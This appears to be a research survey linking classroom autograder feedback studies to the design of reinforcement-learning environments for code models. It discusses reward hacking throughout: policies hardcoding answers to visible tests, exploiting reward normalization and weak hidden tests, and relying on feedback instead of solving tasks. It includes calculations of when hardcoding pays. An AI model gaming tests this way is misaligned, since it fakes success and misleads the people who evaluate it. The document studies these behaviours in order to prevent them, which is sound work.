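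The students who saw the least detail submitted most often, especially in the last three days before a deadline. Hao and colleagues argue that these students were more likely stuck than trying to game the autograder, because their extra submissions did not bring them higher scores. Teachers often see frequent submissions as gaming. *Towards understanding the effective design of automated formative feedback for programming assignments* (Hao, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 76 students, which again found that seeing expected and actual outputs was critical to learning.

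In *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Antensteiner and colleagues, 2025), 212 students at two Austrian universities each solved three short exercises in a 90-minute class, with a different kind of feedback on each. The study used separate tests for the final score. Students averaged 41.4 out of 100 with only compiler messages and their program's own output, 57.5 with test results, and 65.4 with hints from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They averaged between 8 and 9 submissions with each kind of feedback.

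GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the task and the student's code but not the tests, so its hints could not reveal what the tests contained. Even so, students with hints did better on the separate tests than students who saw test results. However, each exercise seems to have had only one kind of feedback, so an easier exercise could explain part of the difference. Of the 85 students who answered a later survey, 56% found test results the most helpful and 26% chose the hints, which sometimes described errors that weren't there.

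In a more recent experiment, *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned feedback in an online web development course. Every student saw the error logs from failed tests. On some assignments, students also got comments written by GPT-4o. The table compares these assignments with those where students had only the logs.

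| Added comment | Time to a correct solution | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three problems, with advice | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| One problem, with advice | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Up to three problems, without advice | 18% less | 18% fewer |

Comments that only described the problems worked at least as well as comments that also gave advice on fixing them. But the analysis covered only assignments that students solved within 30 minutes, so it doesn't show whether the comments helped more students succeed.

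### Replacing test names with counts

At the University of British Columbia, the autograder for a third-year software engineering course used to list every failed test by name. Students often tried to make those tests pass one by one and lost sight of the specification. In *Nudging Student Learning Strategies Using Formative Feedback in Automatically Graded Assessments* (2020), Zamprogno, Holmes and Baniassad replaced the list with the number of tests passed for each of 14 features, such as three of four for the "less than" operator.

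They sorted the tests by breaking one feature at a time in a correct program and noting which tests failed. In the leap-year task, removing the century rule would make `test_february_1900` fail, so that test would belong to a group called "leap years".

The 384 students who saw only counts did about as well as the 380 in the previous term. The median score rose by 1% and the average fell by 1%, although the teachers had also rebalanced some of the tests. Posts on the class forum fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per student, and requests for hints about a particular test disappeared. Of the 237 students who gave usable survey answers, 146 said they turned to their own tests when the autograder reported a failure, and 87 said they wrote new ones. Zamprogno and colleagues report no such figures for the earlier term, so we can't tell from the survey how much the students' habits changed.

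This result doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues' 2019 experiment, where the students with the lowest scores knew which tests had failed but not what output the tests expected. Test names may be less useful than expected outputs. The students in British Columbia were also further along in their studies and had to write their own tests.

### Marmoset's release tokens

A teacher can also let students decide when to ask for detail but limit how often they can ask. Marmoset, an autograder that the University of Maryland introduced in 2004, does this with *release tests*. In *Experiences with Marmoset*, Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues explain that a student whose program passes all the public tests can use a token to run it on the teacher's confidential release tests. The report contains only the number of failed tests and the names of the first two. In a poker project, for example, a student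 might learn that four tests failed, including `testFullHouse` and `testFourOfAKind`. The student can see from the names which kinds of hand went wrong, but still has to work out which cards to try.

Students normally have three tokens, each good for one report, and get each token back 24 hours after using it. A student who starts two weeks before the deadline can get about 40 reports, while one who starts on the last day gets three. The University of Waterloo also starts students with three tokens but restores one every 12 hours, which allows about 30 reports in two weeks. The tokens therefore reward an early start more than they limit the total information a student can get.

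In a survey of 70 students, 53 preferred release tests to results that arrive only after the deadline, and 49 said the tests had encouraged them to start earlier. But 26 said the tests made them less confident, while 24 said they felt more confident. Spacco and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment because they thought it would be unethical to deny some students the system. They also couldn't compare grades with earlier years, because the university had redesigned its courses at the same time.

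One of the teachers noticed that task descriptions no longer had to cover every detail, because students could check their interpretation against the release tests. If a training environment also relied on failure reports to fill in missing details, a model that later worked without those reports would face a vaguer task.

Marmoset also has a setting for how much of an error message students receive. The University of Waterloo recommends that its staff allow the full stack trace and use the test scripts to control what students see. This is flexible, but every script then has to handle unexpected errors safely.

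### Visibility settings in Gradescope

Gradescope, an online grading service, lets teachers choose when students see each test's result. According to its *Autograder Specifications*, a result can appear immediately, after the deadline, when the teacher publishes the grades, or never. If the teacher accepts late work, results set to appear after the deadline stay hidden until the late deadline. A teacher can therefore show students immediately whether their program compiles and hide the results of the graded tests until nobody can resubmit.

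When some tests are hidden, Gradescope also hides the total score. Otherwise, a student who earned all 6 points on the visible tests and saw a total of 8 out of 10 would know they had lost 2 points on the hidden tests. By default, only the teacher sees what the autograder prints. In its documentation, Gradescope advises showing this output to students only if it contains nothing revealing.

According to Otter-Grader's *Grading on Gradescope*, a student who fails only hidden tests sees "All tests passed" in the box for public tests. But if the teacher has made the printed output visible, then once the grades are out, a table in that output shows that the student failed a hidden test.

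The message about public tests can also mislead. CS 2150's *Gradescope FAQ* warns students that passing every public test doesn't guarantee full marks. In training, a policy that receives "All tests passed" may end the episode without checking further. "All visible tests passed" would be more accurate without revealing any further detail.

### Grading the students' own tests

Web-CAT, an open-source autograder, deals more directly with students who don't test their own code. Its project lead at Virginia Tech says it is known for letting teachers grade students on how well they test. Students submit tests with their program, and Web-CAT can check whether the tests are valid, how much of the program they run, and whether the program is correct. Web-CAT's *Provide Student Hints* explains that teachers can also attach hints to their own tests and suppress hints for particular tests.

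In the original thesis on the system, *Web-CAT*, students' programs had significantly fewer bugs than those of earlier classes. But the courses also began teaching students to write tests before code, so the autograder may not be the only cause.

*Teaching Software Testing with Automated Feedback* notes that high *coverage*, meaning that the tests run a large share of the program, does not guarantee good tests. In the leap-year example, tests for January, April, February 2023 and February 2024 run every line of the faulty program, but it passes them all because none of them checks a century year.

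Running the students' tests on deliberately faulty programs, called *mutants*, measures more directly whether the tests can find mistakes. If a student's tests miss a mutant such as the faulty leap-year program, the teacher could suggest rereading the rule for century years. *Instructor-Written Hints as Automated Test Suite Quality Feedback* (Perretta, DeOrio and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on hints about missed mutants, with 4,122 students in two introductory courses. Students who received hints caught slightly more mutants, a statistically significant difference. In 25% of cases, a student caught the mutant in a single revision after the hint.

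A training environment could likewise reward a policy for writing tests that catch faulty programs. The policy would then practise finding mistakes without seeing the graders' tests.

### Submission limits and the regression penalty

Many autograders limit or penalize repeated submissions. PrairieLearn allows unlimited attempts at homework but limits attempts on exams, where later attempts can earn fewer points. According to Rutgers University's *Submissions* page, students can by default submit any number of times but lose marks after the third submission. The course in British Columbia let students request their grade only once every 12 hours.

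In *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021) replaced that delay with a *regression penalty*. Whenever a pair of students submitted a version that scored lower than their previous one, they permanently lost half the difference, so a drop from 89% to 87% took one point off their final grade. The teachers forgave each pair's largest drop. The table compares the first large assignment in two consecutive terms.

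| | No penalty (163 pairs) | Penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

Students submitted about half as often, and far fewer submissions lowered their score. But the penalty may not explain the whole change. The first term's count included routine uploads of unfinished work, because the researchers could not tell them from requests for a grade. In the second term, the researchers also gave students basic tests to run on unfinished code.

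The median grade barely changed, but the average fell by 10 points, so some pairs did much worse. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the earlier grades were inflated because students could submit without risk, though they call this conjecture. Students' comments suggest that caution also played a part. Twelve groups stopped at 90–95% because they thought another submission was too risky, even though the first drop in their score would not have been penalized. Another group waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline.

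Of the 241 students who answered a survey, 83 said the penalty had led them to test their own code more. Nobody could check how good their tests were, because the teachers had stopped giving marks for coverage in the same term and many students no longer handed in their tests.

### Full detail or rationed detail?

Teachers who favour detail argue that students can't learn from a failure they don't understand. *Autograder Lab*, an exercise for computing students, presents this view in a letter from a fictional student who has spent a weekend debugging. The student's autograder names the failed tests but doesn't show the expected or actual output. Hao and colleagues' results support this complaint.

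Teachers who ration detail worry more about what happens when it is always available. Baniassad and colleagues write that students "are learning the grader, not learning the concepts." Three of the four researchers had also run the experiment with counts, which suggests that experienced students can manage with less detail.

Written explanations are a compromise, because they can describe a mistake without giving the expected answer. *CSF2* (Haldeman, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, 2021) presents an autograder that starts from a map of the concepts and skills an assignment requires. It groups programs by the tests they fail, and teachers write a hint for the concept behind each group. *Experiences with test-driven elaborated feedback for teaching introductory programming* (Garcia-Dominguez and Beaumont, 2025) describes a similar method that combines tests with feedback templates. Both methods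 require teachers to anticipate or study common mistakes.

There is much less evidence on whether students hardcode answers, for example by writing `if year == 1900` after reading "expected 28, got 29". Hao and colleagues cite studies in which students using tutoring software abused layered hints whose last layer gave the answer. But neither they nor Baniassad and colleagues report how many programs contained hardcoded answers. The separate tests in Frankford and colleagues' experiment would have given such programs little credit, but the researchers don't compare scores on those tests with scores on the tests students saw, so their results don't show how often students hardcoded answers either.

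### Working without the grader

Finishing an assignment faster doesn't necessarily mean learning more. Frankford and colleagues cite a large randomised study by Umair Ahmed and others, in which tailored feedback helped beginners correct compiler errors faster in lab sessions but did not improve their exam results. By contrast, *Effects of Human vs. Automatic Feedback on Students' Understanding of AI Concepts* (2020) found that students who got human-written comments earned better course grades than students who got automatic feedback. So the content of feedback may matter for lasting learning, although course grades can include the assignments themselves.

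Teaching aims to produce students who can program without the autograder, and a developer can test a trained model the same way, by removing the failure reports. Gehring and colleagues' smaller model improved with feedback but did slightly worse on independent attempts, much like students who get faster in the lab but do no better in the exam. However, a coding agent at work usually still has a compiler and the project's own tests, so a fair test would remove only the graders' reports.

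The size of the classroom effects probably won't carry over to training. A student can remember an explanation and apply it to the next assignment, whereas a policy in ordinary training keeps only what the reward reinforced. Students can also ask teachers and classmates for help. And because they worry about their grades, a penalty can make them more careful on the first day, while a policy changes only after many episodes.

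A regression penalty could still help in training, because repeated repairs sometimes break working code, as Cuadron and Gupta found. But a policy can avoid the penalty by testing each change before submitting it or by stopping after its first acceptable score, as some of the students did. If the policy cannot run its own code, the penalty mostly encourages it to stop early.

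## Using separate tests for feedback and for reward

A training environment can report failures on its visible tests in full and compute the reward only from hidden tests. A branch written to pass a visible test by returning 28 for February 1900 then raises the reward only if a hidden test also checks that month.

### What hardcoding earns

Chen and colleagues illustrate COBALT with a problem that has four visible tests and 16 hidden ones. A program that hardcodes the four visible answers could pass those tests and fail all 16 hidden ones.

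| Tests that set the reward | Share of tests passed | All tests must pass |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 visible tests | 1 | 1 |
| All 20 tests | 0.2 | 0 |
| The 16 hidden tests | 0 | 0 |

The 0.2 reward for hardcoding matters most on hard tasks. If an honest attempt earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its average reward is $p$, so hardcoding earns more whenever $p$ is below 0.2. With 96 hidden tests instead of 16, the threshold would fall to 0.04.

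The policy can also combine the two by making an honest attempt and putting the four branches above it, which earns $p + 0.2(1-p)$ on average. That is more than $p$ unless the policy always succeeds. The real gain is smaller, because a failed honest attempt usually passes some of the visible tests anyway.

Some versions of GRPO magnify small rewards. *MURPHY*'s version divides each program's credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a hardcoded program is the only one of eight to earn a reward, its credit is about +2.6 whether that reward was 0.2 or 1. Without the division, the credit would be +0.175 or +0.875. On a task the policy can't yet solve, a small reward for hardcoding can therefore influence training as much as a full one.

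Requiring every test to pass removes this incentive but also removes all partial credit. Scoring only the hidden tests allows partial credit for real progress and gives no reward for reproducing the visible answers.

### ExecCritic: one visible test and a full suite

ExecCritic (Tao et al., September 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B to fix bugs with feedback from a single test per task. The model sees up to 6,000 characters of the test's output but not its source code. The test is only partly hidden, because the output includes the names of failed tests and a traceback can show assertion lines.

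A patch earns 0.1 if it fails the visible test, 0.2 if it passes only that test, and 1.0 if it also passes the full suite, or 1.5 if the first patch does so. Suppose the first patch has failed, and the policy can either special-case the visible test for a guaranteed 0.2 or attempt a real fix that earns 1.0 with probability $p$ and 0.1 otherwise. The real fix has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds 1/9. The true threshold is lower, because an incomplete fix may also pass the visible test and earn 0.2.

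One published example shows why the second set of tests matters. The documentation tool Sphinx split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma and printed a garbled description. The policy first edited the wrong parser. The visible test's output showed the expected and actual text, and within two rounds the policy found the right parser and fixed it. The official test used a type with square brackets, so a patch that recognised only `dict(str, str)` would have failed it.

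The separation was weaker during training because the visible test came from the official suite. That suite contains tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, along with regression tests. The median task in SWE-bench Verified has only one test of the first kind. The training tasks came from another collection, but if they are similar, many of them had no second test of the new behaviour, and code that special-cased the visible test could have earned the full reward of 1.0. Tao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

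The final evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, with either no feedback or visible tests from one of four sources. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Source of the visible test | Before repair training | After repair training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen trained to write tests | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official suite | 69.4 | 77.6 |

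With feedback from the trained Qwen test writer's tests, the trained repair model solved 11.4 points more than the original model did without feedback. Better first patches account for 7.1 of those points, and feedback added the other 4.3. Before repair training, feedback added 2.9 points, but the two versions of the model started from different patches, so the larger gain doesn't show that training made the model better at revising.

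Poor tests did almost as much harm after training (3.7 points) as before (3.9 points), even though the policy could submit a patch that failed its visible test. It had trained only with correct tests, so it had little practice at handling incorrect ones. COBALT's trained Qwen model also fitted its code to incorrect visible tests, although only hidden tests had counted towards its reward. Using separate tests for feedback and reward therefore doesn't stop a policy from relying too much on test reports.

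The model that writes the tests also can't see everything that determines its reward. It can check that its test fails on the buggy code, but the test must also pass on the official fix, which the model never sees. The environment then runs the test on up to eight other patches already known to be right or wrong. A test that classifies them all correctly earns a reward of 1.0, and one that classifies them poorly earns 0.2. Training the model to imitate 5,000 recorded attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the share of tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the fix from 22.2% to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. All the training was in Python. The model did about as well on Rust and C++, but scored only 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

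Tao and colleagues also trained the repair model in three other ways:

| Repair training | First patch | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback rounds | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| With feedback, no bonus for a correct first patch | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| With feedback from generated tests | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Full method, with feedback from official tests | 68.3 | 72.6 |

Removing the bonus made first patches worse, as one would expect if the policy had learned to wait for the report. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics chips, describes the same risk. It argues that rewarding the final or best version encourages weak first attempts and then heavy reliance on feedback. Its reward therefore depends mainly on the first program, with later corrections as an additional signal.

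Generated tests worked less well in training than official ones, partly because a correct patch that failed a wrong test received a reward of only 0.1. But these differences are small. The bonus, for example, raised the score after feedback by 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500. Each figure comes from three runs of the evaluation, which don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

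### Hidden tests that catch what the visible ones miss

If no hidden test covers a century year, the program with a branch for 1900 earns the full reward. Keeping tests secret doesn't help when they are too weak, as many test suites are.

In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how weak such tests are. They ran model-written programs for contest problems on several test collections, then used official tests or the contest site's own judge to determine which programs were correct. On the hardest problems, only 18% of the programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the tests in TACO, a widely used collection, were correct. With the researchers' own tests, HardTests, the figure was 56%. COBALT's training problems came from a cleaned subset of TACO, so some of its hidden tests may have had this weakness.

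A language model wrote some of the inputs for HardTests directly and wrote programs to generate larger ones. For the most demanding inputs, it first described several flawed solutions, then wrote generators for cases that would break them. For `days_in_month`, it might describe a solution that ignores the century rule, and the generator would produce years like 1800 and 2100. Adding these targeted inputs raised average precision on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs from 65% to 79%. They helped much less on programs written by people, where TACO's tests were slightly more precise than HardTests (81% against 79%).

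He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and the policy saw no feedback. The table gives the results on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Tests used in training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
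| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training on the weaker tests slightly lowered the score for single attempts. The clearest difference, in the last column, is eight problems, and it comes from one training run with each test set. TACO's tests also rejected about 21% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct programs, compared with 8% for HardTests, so some of HardTests' advantage may come from fewer false failures rather than better coverage.

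Stricter tests sometimes change the kind of program a policy writes more than the number of tasks it solves. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies on contest problems, some with rewards that ignored tests above a certain input size. The policies trained only on small inputs wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory on large ones. Policies trained on every test wrote fewer of these but gave more wrong answers on hard problems, so the overall share solved hardly changed. With 100 times the normal time limit, 16% to 40% of the programs that had run out of time or memory passed the full suite.

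Generating good hidden tests automatically is difficult too. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), every model struggled to expose the harder faults, and human experts did much better, though those models are now old. When the reward has to rely on a few public tests, a trained model can estimate whether a program would pass stricter ones. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) trains one to predict whether a program that passes the public tests will also pass the private ones. These predictions can be wrong, and a policy trained against them could learn to exploit the errors.

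### Overlap and unstated requirements

Visible and hidden tests should check the same rules on different inputs. If the reward is the share of hidden tests passed, and four of the 16 hidden tests repeat the visible ones, a program that hardcodes the answers to those four earns 0.25. That is more than the 0.20 it would earn if the reward counted 20 different tests, including those four.

A random split avoids exact duplicates between the visible and hidden tests but may leave a rule without a hidden test. If only one of 20 tests covers century years and the environment picks four visible tests at random, that rule will have no hidden test a fifth of the time. It is safer to group the tests by rule and put at least one from each group in each set. For the century rule, 1900 could be visible and 2000 and 2100 hidden, since those two catch different mistakes.

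The task description must also state every behaviour the hidden tests check. The original `days_in_month` program returns 31 for month 13. If a hidden test expects an error instead and the description doesn't mention invalid months, a program that follows the description can lose the whole reward, and no report will explain why. Training would then favour policies that guess what the test author tends to check. To prevent this, the description can say that months outside 1 to 12 must raise an error, without revealing which months the tests use.

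When good solutions disagree on a test's output, the problem description may have a gap. He et al. kept a test only if human-written solutions agreed on its output. A designer can apply the same check to hidden tests and reread the description wherever two trusted solutions differ.

### Measuring the held-out gap during training

The environment already runs both sets of tests, so it can record the held-out gap at every update. A rising gap is the warning sign. The gap may start well above zero if the visible tests are easier than the hidden ones, because even programs that don't exploit the tests will then do better on the visible ones.

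Figures from a single update are too noisy to act on, so the designer should average over many updates. ExecCritic uses 128 attempts per update. If 60 of those programs pass every visible test and 12 of the 60 fail a hidden one, the failure rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The true margin is wider because several of the programs address the same task.

A steady gap doesn't rule out overfitting either. Because the hidden tests set the reward, the policy can fit them too over many passes, and the gap may even shrink. A third set of tests, used for neither feedback nor reward, would reveal this. It could be small and run only occasionally.

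### What published environments return and score

The table compares seven training environments from 2025 and 2026.

| Environment | What the policy reads after a failure | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (COBALT) | One failing visible test, with expected and actual output | Hidden tests only |
| Tao and colleagues (ExecCritic) | Output of one test, without its source | Mostly the full suite, with 0.1 extra for passing the visible test alone |
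| *MURPHY* | The result of every test, with error messages | Share passed of the same tests, including credit for later revisions |
| *Beyond Binary* | Execution feedback from the test suite | Partial credit on the same suite |
| *MusaCoder* | Feedback from compiling, running and checking the program | Mainly the first program, with later revisions as an extra signal |
| He and colleagues (HardTests) | Nothing, since there is only one attempt | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
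| Zheng and colleagues | Output of its own Python or terminal commands, in two of three setups | 1 if every test below a size limit passes, otherwise 0 |

COBALT separates feedback tests from reward tests most strictly, while *MURPHY* and *Beyond Binary* don't separate them at all. COBALT, ExecCritic and *MURPHY* never train the same policy with and without separate tests, so their results can't show how much separate tests reduce hardcoding or whether they slow learning.

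The environments also differ in what happens once the visible tests pass. ExecCritic submits the patch at once, which saves computation but gives the policy no chance to generalise a narrow fix. COBALT reports that all visible tests have passed and prompts the policy to check the program again for hidden cases.

### How many failures to show

COBALT shows one failing test at a time and *MURPHY* shows them all, but neither experiment compares the two approaches. Chen and colleagues chose a single test for COBALT to resemble sites like LeetCode. Showing one test also limits what the policy can copy. With three attempts, only the first two reports can influence a later program, and they reveal at most two of the answers to the four visible tests.

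The drawback is that one example can fit several wrong rules, as the February 1900 failure does. Also showing that the program correctly returned 29 for February 2000 would rule out one of them, so two well-chosen results may be more useful than one failure or a long list. Adnan and Kuhn found that one trace generally worked better than several, which is a reason to keep the list short, but they tested models with fixed weights, not models in training.

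### Whether to rotate the visible tests

An environment could show different tests each time a task comes up, so that an answer memorised in one episode is less useful in the next. But if it draws them from the whole suite, few tests stay secret. With four of 20 tests shown at a time, the policy will have seen about 18 after ten passes. The environment should instead choose them from a fixed pool, for example by showing four tests from the same eight each time and never showing the other twelve.

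There is a case for keeping the test fixed within an episode. Tao and colleagues point out that a fixed test gives the policy a stable target, while a changing test can correct weak evidence but also changes the standard the program has to meet. With GRPO, it also makes sense to use the same visible tests for every episode in a group. Otherwise, one episode may receive a higher reward than another only because its report was more helpful.

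COBALT, *MURPHY* and ExecCritic don't test rotation, so its effect on either hardcoding or repair remains a matter of argument in their work.

### Whether to reduce the detail over time

A designer might start training by showing the model expected and actual outputs, later show only the failing input, and finish with only the verdict. The early detail would make success common enough for GRPO to learn from, and removing it would make the policy find more of the faults itself. But the policy might stop improving once the detail is gone, or forget how to use the detailed reports it will still get in ordinary work.

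The same three sets of experiments don't test this either. The closest evidence comes from ExecCritic, where a bonus for a correct first patch made the policy less dependent on feedback, even though the feedback stayed the same. *MusaCoder*'s reward is also meant to reduce that dependence.

A direct test would train copies of one policy on the same tasks, with the same hidden tests setting the reward. One copy would get full detail throughout, another only verdicts, and a third would move gradually from one to the other. A fourth would get the same mixture as the third but in random order, because any benefit to the third might come from the variety rather than the schedule. The researchers would then give every copy new tasks under both kinds of feedback and count both correct programs and hardcoded answers.
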